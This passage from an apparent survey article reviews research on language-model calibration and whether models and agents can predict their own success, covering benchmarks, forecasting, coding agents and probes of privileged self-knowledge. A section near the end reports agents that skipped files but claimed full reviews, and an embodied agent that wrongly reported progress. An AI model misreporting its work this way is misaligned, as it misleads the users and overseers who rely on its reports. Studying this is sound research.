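Difficulty in the last row is one minus the best achievable chance. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as the actual chance does, and a slope of 1 means that confidence doesn't respond to difficulty at all. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 1.00. Its stated confidence averaged about 80% and barely changed with the margin.

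Some of the reasoning models may have recalled the life tables. A language model used to check the reasoning flagged strong signs of recall in about 70% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half of those from o3. Recall can't be the whole explanation, because only one of Claude Sonnet 3.7's 751 replies showed such signs, and the model still had an ECE of 0.04 and a slope of 0.18.

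### The same answer in the model's own name

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. A chat model receives a conversation as a series of messages, each marked as coming from the user or from the assistant, which is the model itself. The researchers kept the question and answer the same, put the answer in either the assistant's message or the user's, and asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct.

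On MMLU, six open models were more confident in the same answer when it was presented as their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 27 with phrases. On maths problems, questions about common misconceptions and a version of MMLU without answer options, the average differences ranged from 7 to 20 points. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias on MMLU, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points.

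This is the opposite of sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with the user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the models treat an answer as likely to be right because they gave it. On MMLU, the researchers put all four options into the assistant's messages in turn, including ones the model would never have chosen. Since a model usually gives the answer it rates highest, some of the difference may be a reasonable response to the false premise that the model chose the answer itself.

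Calibration was worse when the answer was in the assistant's message, and the extra confidence from this bias went to wrong answers as well as right ones. Only one of the four options could be right, so the confidences in them should have added up to 100%. With the answer in the assistant's message, they added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on the method. With the answer in the user's message, they added up to between 135% and 243%.

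The remedy takes one extra run, in which the user copies the model's answer into a new message, as if someone else had written it, and asks the model how likely it is to be correct. On MMLU, this lowered the ECE by 0.10 when confidence was measured with P(True), 0.18 with percentages and 0.26 with phrases.

The same bias may have affected results on HaluEval, one of Michael and colleagues' question sets, in which models judge ready-made answers. About half of the answers were deliberately false, but the prompt presented them all as the model's own earlier answers. Average stated confidence was 96% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 76% for GPT-4o, although only 52% of the answers were right. The average for o3 was 54%, so the framing did not mislead every model.

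### Forecasting real events

Questions about the future are useful tests because no model can have seen the answers in training. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a set of questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade on the outcomes of events. Five models forecast the answers to 300 questions about sport, politics, entertainment and other subjects, all settled in October and November 2025.

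| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence in its answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 points |
| Kimi K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-5.2, extended reasoning | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 points |

All five models were overconfident. When they were more than 90% confident, they were wrong between 15% and 32% of the time. Their accuracy wasn't impressive either, since always answering "no" would have been right 60% of the time.

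Nel's headline results are much worse than this. They give GPT-5.2 an ECE of 0.395, against 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5, and Nel concludes that extended reasoning harms calibration. The GPT-5.2 figure is probably the result of a scoring error. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2's accuracy and related scores imply that it answered "no" about 230 times, yet it gave a probability below 50% only once. It evidently stated its confidence in its own answer, so the scoring treated a "no" with 95% confidence as a 95% forecast of "yes". The published ECE is almost exactly the difference between GPT-5.2's average confidence of 80% and the 40% of questions that resolved to "yes".

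DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen seem to have made the same mistake on some questions. The probabilities from Claude Opus 4.5 mostly match its answers, so its Brier score of 0.227 should be about right. That is barely better than the 0.24 a forecaster would get by always saying 40%. The figures in the table don't depend on how the models read the prompt. They also don't clearly show the effect of reasoning, since GPT-5.2 did slightly better than Qwen3 and worse than the other three.

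### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam provides the longest public record of models' stated confidence on hard questions. Its 2,500 questions, mostly at graduate level or beyond, come from nearly 1,000 experts. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created it because models already scored above 90% on tests like MMLU (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). Each model states its confidence with each answer, and the leaderboard lists root-mean-square calibration error next to accuracy.

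Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that models had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80% when the benchmark appeared in early 2025. By August 2025, the most accurate model on an earlier version of the leaderboard, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, had an accuracy of 25% and a calibration error of 50%. In the late 2026 version, the most accurate model with a listed calibration error has an accuracy of 55% and an error of 39%. Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* names some of the models in between.

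Like ECE, this error falls when a model that always states the same high confidence becomes more accurate. At a constant 90%, an accuracy of 5% gives an error of 85%, and an accuracy of 45% gives an error of 45%. The last column shows what each model's error would be if it always stated 90%:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it always stated 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80% | 86% |
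| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% | 84% |
| Most accurate model, August 2025 | 25.3% | 50% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 44% |
| Second on the list, late 2026 | 46.5% | 20% | 44% |
| First on the list, late 2026 | 54.8% | 39% | 35% |

Rising accuracy alone would therefore produce much of the fall in calibration error since early 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and the model at the top of the list did slightly worse than a constant 90% confidence would have. The second model on the list is the exception. Its average confidence was at most 66.5%, because average confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the calibration error. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the same accuracy but a calibration error two and a half times as large. Similarly, two models in August 2025 had accuracies of 22% and 20% but calibration errors of 72% and 34%. Accuracy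 doesn't determine calibration, and some developers have calibrated their models much better than others.

The newest models can't be as overconfident on average, because they get more questions right. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 80% right on HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions, so its average confidence there can exceed its accuracy by at most 20 points. For models this accurate, AUROC is the more useful measure.

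Wrong answer keys also inflate the measured calibration error. According to an earlier copy of the Wikipedia article on *Humanity's Last Exam*, an investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the answers to the benchmark's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. If a model gives the true answer with 95% confidence but the key is wrong, the answer is marked incorrect and the model looks overconfident.

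### Is the hard-easy effect a fault or an artefact?

A perfectly calibrated forecaster can show a hard-easy effect. Forecaster A gave all ten tasks a 60% chance, and six succeeded. If we call the four failures hard and the six successes easy, A was 60 points too confident on the hard tasks and 40 points too cautious on the easy ones. But A had no way to tell them apart, and its forecasts were right on average. Sorting tests by how well a model did on them also defines difficulty by the outcome, though in a milder form.

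Humanity's Last Exam sent questions that required an exact answer to human review only if several leading models had failed them, and about 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions reached review. Suppose a calibrated model states 80% confidence on 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. A filter that keeps only its failures leaves 200 questions on which its confidence is 80% and its accuracy is zero. The calibration errors above 80% reported in early 2025 are therefore a poor guide to how overconfident those models were on ordinary questions. Later models weren't used in the filtering, which may partly explain their lower errors, though they probably share some of the older models' mistakes.

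Michael and colleagues favour regression to the mean, an explanation from research on people. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so when questions get harder, accuracy falls further than confidence. This explains why the effect is so common. It also means that the average overconfidence of nine points depends on the choice of tests. If they had used only the science trivia and the reading questions, they would have reported that language models are underconfident.

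LifeEval is the best evidence that there is also something wrong with the models. Each question includes the margin, which indicates how difficult it is. The actual chances come from life tables, so luck in the models' answers doesn't affect which questions count as hard or easy. Random noise in the stated confidence would mostly average out at each margin, except near 0% and 100%, where it can push in only one direction. Yet between the narrowest margin and the widest, the actual chance rose by 82 percentage points and stated confidence by only 46. The reasoning models had much smaller slopes, which shows that the measurement doesn't inevitably produce this result.

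A related claim, that weaker models are more overconfident, has less support. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (Ghosh and Panday, 2026) compares four models and likens the result to the finding that unskilled people overrate themselves. Average stated confidence was at least 95% for three of the four, and when confidence is about the same across models, the least accurate one will be the most overconfident. The data also look faulty. The weakest model, Kimi K2, scored 6.6% on a four-option test where guessing would average 25%. For two of the other models, the reported spread of confidence is mathematically impossible for values between 0 and 100 with the reported averages.

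The hard-easy effect limits how much post-hoc calibration can help. A correction fitted to GPT-4o's answers on the reading questions would raise a typical confidence of 79% to about 93%. The same correction would also raise its confidence on the logic puzzles, where it was already 50 points too high. The held-out questions used to fit a correction therefore have to be about as hard for the model as the questions it will be used to answer.

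## Can AI agents foresee whether they will finish a task?

A language model asked for Handel's birthplace has all the information it will use before it starts answering, but an agent repairing a login service gets more as it works. It reads a file, runs a test, gets an error message it could not have predicted, and chooses its next step accordingly. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* therefore defines an agent's uncertainty over its whole trajectory, the full sequence of its actions and what it observes after each one. The definition also covers a single answer, which is a trajectory with one step.

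Write $a_i$ for the agent's $i$-th action, $o_i$ for the observation that follows, and $h_i$ for everything that came before. The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is

$$P(\tau)=\prod_i P(a_i\mid h_i)\,P(o_i\mid h_i,a_i)$$

and the success probability is the sum of $P(\tau)$ over all trajectories that succeed. The model's token probabilities supply only the first factor. The second depends on the test suite, the network or the customer at the other end of a chat. The sum also covers every route to success, while the agent takes only one. If it is equally likely to open either of two files first, that choice halves the probability of its trajectory but may have no effect on whether the repair works.

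### Scoring a whole run

Higher token probabilities can even mean that an agent is more likely to fail. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) tested sequence probability, the product of the token probabilities, on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent uses tools and follows company policy. The AUROC was 0.21 for airline tasks and 0.30 for retail tasks, so failed runs usually had a higher probability than successful ones. One possible reason is that every extra step lowers the product, and some tasks can't be done in a few steps. The agent's stated confidence was little better or worse than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.52.

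Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, scored each action separately and combined the scores in several ways, using five models and 478 tool-use tasks. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, the average score over all actions had an AUROC of 0.73, but the score of the first action alone had an AUROC of 0.23, meaning that higher scores tended to go with failure. For GPT-4o mini, one version of the lowest score in the run had an AUROC of 0.72 on retail tasks and 0.24 on telecom tasks. A user would therefore need past results from the same model and the same kind of task to know whether a high score points to success or failure.

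They also ran each agent three more times per task and measured how well the runs agreed. The last column averages the best AUROC that each kind of method achieved for each model and dataset, which inflates the scores of methods with many variants.

| What the score uses | Extra work per task | Average of best AUROCs |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the actions | None | 0.63 |
| The agent's judgement of its own transcript | One reading | 0.69 |
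| Agreement between closing messages | Three more runs | 0.60 |
| Agreement between the kinds of action taken | Three more runs | 0.71 |
| Agreement between outcomes, judged by another model | Three more runs and three judgements | 0.69 |

Closing messages perform worst, probably because an agent can report the same success after doing different things. Agreement between outcomes can also fail as a predictor when most runs fail. GPT-4o mini completed only 11% of the telecom tasks, so the judge was mostly comparing failures with other failures, and the AUROC fell to 0.34.

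### Forecasts when failure costs money

The simplest alternative is to ask the model for a forecast before it starts work. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) did this in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, testing Llama, GPT and Claude models on 1,140 short Python tasks that each take a single reply. They turned reasoning off because a model could otherwise have solved the task in its hidden reasoning before giving its forecast.

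Every model overestimated its success rate, despite a warning in the prompt that a failure would be very costly. Most had an AUROC above 0.5. More capable Llama and GPT models were no better at forecasting than less capable ones. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily with capability and AUROC seemed to rise, but most still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

Barkan and colleagues then gave each model 512 sequences of nine contracts, and the model could accept or decline each contract. Correct code earned $1, incorrect code cost $1, and declining cost nothing. All the original models had solved the same half of the tasks and failed the other half. Accepting everything therefore earns nothing on average, and perfect foresight earns 50 cents per contract. Earlier contracts in a sequence and their results stayed in the conversation, so the model could learn from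 them.

If a model accepts a share $s$ of the tasks it can do and a share $f$ of those it can't, its average profit per contract is $(s-f)/2$. A model that accepts 98% of the first kind and 94% of the second earns 2 cents per contract. If it becomes more cautious and accepts 65% and 35%, it earns 15 cents, although it may still rank the tasks in the same order.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's AUROC did not rise over the nine contracts, but by the fifth contract it was accepting only about half the time, and its profits grew. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts at nearly the same rate as at the start and earned about nothing. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn more. Even at the ninth contract, every model still predicted a success rate above 50%. The experiment left out tasks that some models solved and others failed, which are probably the hardest to predict.

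The models' decisions mostly fitted their stated probabilities. Each accepted a contract when its estimate exceeded some threshold, which could depend on its profits so far. If $u(w)$ is the value it places on a profit of $w$ dollars, it should be indifferent at the threshold $p_T$:

$$p_T\,u(w+1)+(1-p_T)\,u(w-1)=u(w)$$

A contractor who cares only about average profit has a threshold of 50%. With a threshold of 70%, losing a dollar counts 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 times, as much as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse by this measure, but some of this caution may come from the prompt, which told them to decline any contract they weren't confident about. Their bad decisions came mainly from overestimating their chances of success.

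### Estimates during the work

Barkan and colleagues tested whether an agent's forecasts of its own success improve as it learns more about the task. They used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes a reported fault in an existing program. The agent had up to 70 tool calls and estimated its chance of success after each one. The study covered ten models, four of them with reasoning turned on.

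All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they would later solve. It then fell below its starting value as their confidence slowly rose on tasks they would fail. Four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, had a significantly higher AUROC for their estimates after submission than for their first estimates. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

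Kaddour and colleagues had one agent write patches for 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, while separate agents built on the same model estimated each patch's chance of working. They call an agent's chance of success P(IS), by analogy with P(IK). The first estimator saw only the task and the existing code, and the last ones saw the finished patch. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
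|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that worked | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after it | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Same, when told to find bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC after | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| AUROC when told to find bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |
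| Best Brier score of the three | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Brier score of a constant forecast at the success rate | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

None of these forecasters beat the constant forecaster in the last row. They were also more likely to overrate a faulty patch than to underrate a working one. Across models and methods, 62% of the estimates for faulty patches were 70% or higher, while 11% of those for working patches were below 30%.

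For all three models, the estimate made before the work had a slightly higher AUROC than the ordinary review afterwards. With so few successes (22 for Gemini), none of these differences is significant, but Kaddour and colleagues plausibly suggest that a reviewer may be swayed by code that looks reasonable. In one task, about dark mode in a web browser, the agent estimating beforehand gave 45% because the exact name of a setting was hard to know without outside documentation. The reviewer saw a tidy patch and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

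The estimates fell as the work progressed. Claude's average fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters, which was ten points too low. GPT's average fell from 67% to 47% and Gemini's from 87% to 67%. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet". Average confidence differed by no more than about five points between runs that would succeed and runs that would fail, so these estimates were little help in deciding which runs to stop. Claude's confidence even fell slightly further in the successful runs. Gemini may be an exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

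These agents' confidence fell during the work, while that of Barkan and colleagues' Sonnet models rose. The tasks here were harder, and the estimates came from a second agent that read an unfinished record, with a prompt to consider signs of confusion. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the working agent rated its own progress.

Kaddour and colleagues also checked whether agents favour patches from their own model. Both GPT and Gemini gave GPT's patches a higher chance of success. On average, GPT gave its own patches 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. GPT may therefore have rated its own patches higher because they were better, not because of favouritism.

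### Does looking for bugs add information?

Telling the reviewer to search for bugs lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one case, a one-line patch that added a field to a list failed. The ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success, while the bug-hunting reviewer found that a later function would drop the field and gave it 25%.

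Lower estimates would have improved the ECE even without such discoveries. If the average estimate is 73% and 35% of patches work, subtracting 12 points from every estimate reduces the error without changing the ranking. Kaddour and colleagues therefore separately measured how much the prompt lowered the estimates for working patches and for faulty ones.

| | Drop for working patches | Drop for faulty patches | p-value of the difference |
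|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 |

For GPT, the prompt lowered the reviewer's estimates of success whether or not the work had faults. For the other two models, it seems to have helped the reviewer find real faults, although 100 tasks are too few to be sure.

If a prompt only shifts the estimates, a fitted mapping can do the same for less money. Platt scaling of GPT's ordinary reviews gave an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for bug-hunting, which also cost more than twice as much per patch. The 0.01 is probably too low, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a measured ECE of about 0.04 on average with 100 patches. The mapping may have been tested on the same patches used to fit it. More importantly, the original reviews had an AUROC of only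 0.58, so most of the corrected estimates must lie fairly close to 35%, and the engineer, who needs 90% before she can skip a check, would still check nearly every patch.

### When a run becomes predictable

On research tasks, AI agents seem to predict their own success well only at the very end. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models search the web for answers to hard questions and state their confidence at every step. Confidence stated at the last step predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities exceeded 0.60, and all were still below 0.70 when the runs were 90% complete. The models were overconfident throughout. At the halfway point, their average confidence was 77%, but 31% of the runs succeeded.

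Li and colleagues explain this by path switching. An agent looking for a headmaster who taught a Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador may start by searching ambassadors, give up, and start again with laureates. Its confidence during the first search is a poor guide to whether the second will succeed. On BrowseComp, one of the three question sets, 87% of runs included at least one switch. Before the last switch, confidence was almost unrelated to whether the run succeeded, and afterwards it was moderately related. That fits the explanation, but the relationship may also be stronger after the last switch because those steps come later in the run, when the agent has more evidence.

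Coding seems to be different. On TerminalBench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, three of the models had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 at the halfway point. Li and colleagues found fewer switches on these tasks and suggest that commands commit the agent to its path by changing files.

For web research, it is better to let a run finish before deciding whether to repeat it. Flagging runs with confidence below 90% at the halfway point caught 96% of failures, but only 64% of the flagged runs failed, compared with 62% of all runs. At the end, the same rule caught 76% of failures, and 88% of the flagged runs had failed. Restarting runs that ended with low confidence gave higher accuracy than making the agent stop and reflect midway, with a similar number of steps.

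Training can make an agent's forecasts useful earlier, but these are mainly forecasts about the task. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent in ALFWorld, a text-based game of household chores, by rewarding the confidence it stated at every step with a Brier score against the final result. ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning that success is rare, as its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. AUROC over the first three steps also rose, from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

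AUROC can also mislead here because failed attempts last longer, so a late step probably belongs to a failure. Over all steps, a rule that only counts steps did at least as well as the trained agents' confidence. Hathidara removed this advantage by looking at early steps, then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and found no detectable improvement from training. The agent had learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts were going wrong. In a second game, TextWorld, training raised the AUROC for attempts at the same task by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the whole episode. The method also needs a record of which runs succeeded, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that such labels are often unavailable.

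### Have newer models changed the picture?

Newer agents succeed more often, which reduces overconfidence even if their forecasts stay the same. *Ouroboros* (2026) reports two agents that each solved 58% to 60% of 655 SWE-bench Pro tasks. An average forecast of 73% would be about 14 points too high for them, compared with 38 points too high for GPT-5.2-Codex.

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) had agents rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation and then rate their work. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their scores on hidden tests by 20 points on average, and their ratings correlated little with the results. The later Opus 5 scored 96.8% in a similar experiment, which left room for it to overrate itself by only about three points.

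*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test of recent models, gave 100 tasks in simulated homes to eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The tasks ranged from simple gestures to chores with several parts. About half of the runs included unannounced mishaps, such as a dropped object. The models predicted which parts of each task they would complete and stated their confidence that this prediction was exactly right.

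Before the work began, this confidence had an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.87, much higher than in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment. However, it is also easier to distinguish a wave of the hand from a long chore than one software repair from another. The predictions became more accurate as the work went on, but confidence generally remained too high, and the ECE was still between 0.09 and 0.35 after the work. A fitted S-shaped curve lowered the ECE for every model on held-out tasks.

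The models often misjudged what they had just done. One model had to eat some bread but ate an aubergine, inferred that the bread was gone and reported progress with 96% confidence. When a model wrongly believed that it had made progress, its confidence in the final outcome tended to rise.

Agents' final reports have the same weakness. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files. In 68% of runs the agent did not read every file, and in 80% of those runs it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the files it had skipped. Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that really had.

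## Does a model know more about its own success than another model does?

When a coding agent gives its patch a 92% chance of working, a second agent could read the same task and patch and make its own estimate. Many methods for self-estimates assume that the first agent's estimate is better because that agent has privileged knowledge, which is information about its own correctness that no outside model can recover. For instance, a model's activations might differ depending on whether it remembers a birthplace or makes one up.

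One test is to train two models on the same record of the first model's right and wrong answers, then have both predict how the first will do on new questions. If the first model has privileged knowledge of itself, it should predict its own success better than the second model does.

This test needs an outside predictor because a model can seem to be using information about its internal state when it is using only the question. Language models can learn to predict labels computed from their own activations, and some researchers had taken this as evidence of introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) gave the same task to simple classifiers that saw only the words of the input, and these did at least as well.

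### Two models predict each other

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran the test with Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on the exam questions of MMLU. Each model wrote free-form replies, and another model marked them using the answer key. Xiao and colleagues then trained each model on its own record and, separately, on the other's, with about 10,000 marked replies each time. The trained predictors output a probability that the named model is right. One version sees only the question and the other also sees the reply. These are the AUROCs:

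| Predictor | Qwen's success, from the question | Llama's success, from the question | Qwen's success, with the reply | Llama's success, with the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 | 0.838 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.784 | 0.788 |

Xiao and colleagues emphasise the comparison between accuracies. From the question alone, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2% accuracy. These two figures are not very informative by themselves, because Llama gets 78.3% of the questions right, so a predictor that always said "right" would do just as well. The AUROCs are more informative, and show that both predictors had learned something and that Llama had no advantage in predicting itself.

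When both models saw Llama's reply, Qwen predicted Llama's success much better than Llama did. Qwen is the stronger model on MMLU, so it is better at detecting wrong answers. Comparing the average of the two self-predictions with the average of the two cross-predictions can separate this general skill from self-knowledge, because each average includes each model once as predictor and once as subject. From the question alone, the averages are 0.755 for self-prediction and 0.743 for cross-prediction. With the reply, they are 0.813 and 0.830. Self-prediction is higher in the first case and lower in the second, so it has no consistent advantage.

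Fine-tuning might have weakened a model's private signal about its own answers, so Xiao and colleagues also tested five smaller models without fine-tuning them. The models' AUROCs averaged 0.69 both for judging their own answers and for judging each other's. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five models, but its AUROC was lowest on its own answers, at 0.79, compared with 0.82 to 0.84 on the others'. A likely reason is that a model checking its own wrong answer tends to repeat the false belief that led to it, while a different model might disagree.

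### One predictor for eight models

If models have no special insight into themselves, a predictor may as well learn from many of them at once. Xiao and colleagues built what they call a generalised correctness model by training Qwen3-8B on graded replies from eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, including Qwen3-8B itself. Each training example names the model that wrote the reply. The table gives AUROC, then ECE, on MMLU. A model's own confidence here is P(True), the probability it gives, when asked, that its reply is right.

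| Subject system | Its own confidence | Predictor trained on this system alone | General predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.58 / 0.200 | 0.80 / 0.029 | 0.85 / 0.025 |
| Phi-3-mini, not among the eight | 0.64 / 0.042 | 0.85 / 0.026 | 0.88 / 0.017 |
| Qwen3-32B, not among the eight | 0.86 / 0.074 | 0.88 / 0.022 | 0.88 / 0.029 |

A user who wanted at most 5% errors among the answers they accepted could keep 30% more of Llama3-70B's answers by using the general predictor instead of Llama's own confidence.

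The comparison with the models' own confidence is uneven, because the general predictor had trained on tens of thousands of graded answers and those models had no training in judging answers. A fairer comparison is with a large model trained on its own graded answers. After such training, Llama3-70B had an AUROC of 0.79, below the 0.85 of a general predictor about a ninth of its size. Qwen2.5-72B tied with the general predictor at 0.84.

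The general predictor also did better than predictors built on the same Qwen3-8B but trained on only one model's record. Over the eight models, its average AUROC was 0.866 against 0.825, and the ECEs were nearly equal. It had eight times as many training examples, which may explain part of its lead. Training time doesn't explain all of it, because on Llama3.1-8B the general predictor stayed ahead, 0.91 to 0.89, when both kinds could train until they stopped improving.

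To find out what the predictors use, Xiao and colleagues removed parts of their input. These are the AUROCs for predicting Llama3.1-8B:

| What the predictor sees | Trained on Llama3.1-8B alone | General predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen letter | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and whole reply | 0.857 | 0.890 |

A predictor that sees only the question can learn only which kinds of questions the model tends to get right. If it also sees the answer letter, it can compare the model's choice with its own answer. Xiao and colleagues attribute the further gain from seeing the whole reply to phrasing, such as whether the model writes "I believe" before its answer. But the reply also includes the model's reasoning, which can exceed 1,000 tokens on maths questions, so some of the gain may come from spotting mistakes there.

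When Xiao and colleagues removed the model's name from the version of the general predictor that is given the question and letter, AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847, and accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%. The predictor therefore seems to have learned mostly which answers are right and which questions are hard, and little about the tendencies of particular models.

The predictor transfers less well to new questions than to new models. After training on MMLU, it ranked answers to TriviaQA's trivia questions about as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA itself (AUROC 0.896 against 0.895), but its probabilities were less well calibrated (ECE 0.105 against 0.023). Post-hoc calibration on 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the ECE to 0.031 and left the AUROC unchanged.

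Even on familiar questions, an external predictor's calibration depends on how it was trained. A predictor whose weights were updated after every example had an ECE of 0.146, compared with 0.025 for one updated after every 16 examples, though the first was slightly more accurate.

### What agreement between models can hide

Models often fail on the same questions, which could hide privileged knowledge in such tests. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found that two models of similar size were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. If Llama's activations perfectly revealed whether Llama would be right, someone could use them to predict Qwen's success on factual questions with about 80% accuracy, without any information about Qwen. So even if both models had excellent private signals, a test on all questions would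 show little benefit from using a model's own activations instead of the other's.

Ashuach and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. The probes used the activations at the last token of the question, before the answer begins. For Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, they compared a probe on the model's own activations with probes on other models' activations for the same question. On the full test sets, the model's own activations had no consistent advantage. Gemma's activations were somewhat better than other models' at predicting whether Gemma would answer factual questions correctly, but they were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models' success.

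They then looked only at test questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The model's own activations predicted its success better than the best outside activations for all three models on all three factual datasets, but had no such advantage on maths.

Ashuach and colleagues trained every probe on all kinds of questions and tested it on the disagreements. Training only on the disagreements would have spoiled the test, because on those questions Qwen is right exactly when Llama is wrong. A probe on Llama's activations could learn to recognise when Llama will succeed and predict the opposite for Qwen. Llama's activations would then seem to contain information about Qwen, although the probe had only reversed a signal about Llama.

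### How large is the private signal?

Ashuach and colleagues give the factual advantage as about 5%, which is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the model's own activations cover:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{own}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{outside}}}{1-\text{AUROC}_{\text{outside}}}$$

A 5% advantage means the model's own probe scores 0.525 when the outside probe scores 0.50. The differences in AUROC were mostly between 0.015 and 0.035.

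Both kinds of probe did badly on the disagreements. The published differences and percentages imply that the models' own probes, averaged over layers, had AUROCs of roughly 0.50 to 0.57 on factual disagreements, compared with about 0.74 to 0.80 on all factual questions. The signal is statistically detectable but of little use by itself for deciding which answers to accept. At the best layer, the advantage of the models' own probes was larger, up to 0.08 for Gemma on TriviaQA, but Gemma's own probe still reached only about 0.56.

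The test may also exaggerate how much a model's own activations add. A probe trained on all questions to predict Qwen's success from Llama's activations will learn to rely on signs of Llama's success, because the two models usually succeed or fail on the same questions. On questions where only one model succeeds, those signs predict the wrong outcome by construction. The outside probe can then do worse than a probe with no private information, and several of the implied outside scores are slightly below 0.50. The result is still evidence for privileged knowledge, since Llama's activations could lower the probe's score in this way only if they contained a signal specific to Llama.

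The difference between facts and maths plausibly arises because a model's recall of a fact, such as where Handel was born, depends on its own training, while the difficulty of a maths problem depends largely on the problem, which every model can read. The advantage on facts was absent in the early layers and grew from about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network, roughly where other research places the recall of facts.

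The factual answers were at most 32 tokens long, whereas the models could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning for a maths problem. A probe that reads the question can't detect a mistake made halfway through the solution, so the maths result doesn't show whether a private signal appears during the reasoning.

Kadavath and colleagues tried an early version of the disagreement test in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They took two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data and trained each to estimate from a question how likely it was to answer correctly. Each model gave higher estimates to the trivia questions that only it got right than to those that only the other got right. This fits with privileged knowledge, but each model had been trained on its own record of right and wrong answers and could have learned from it which topics it was good at.

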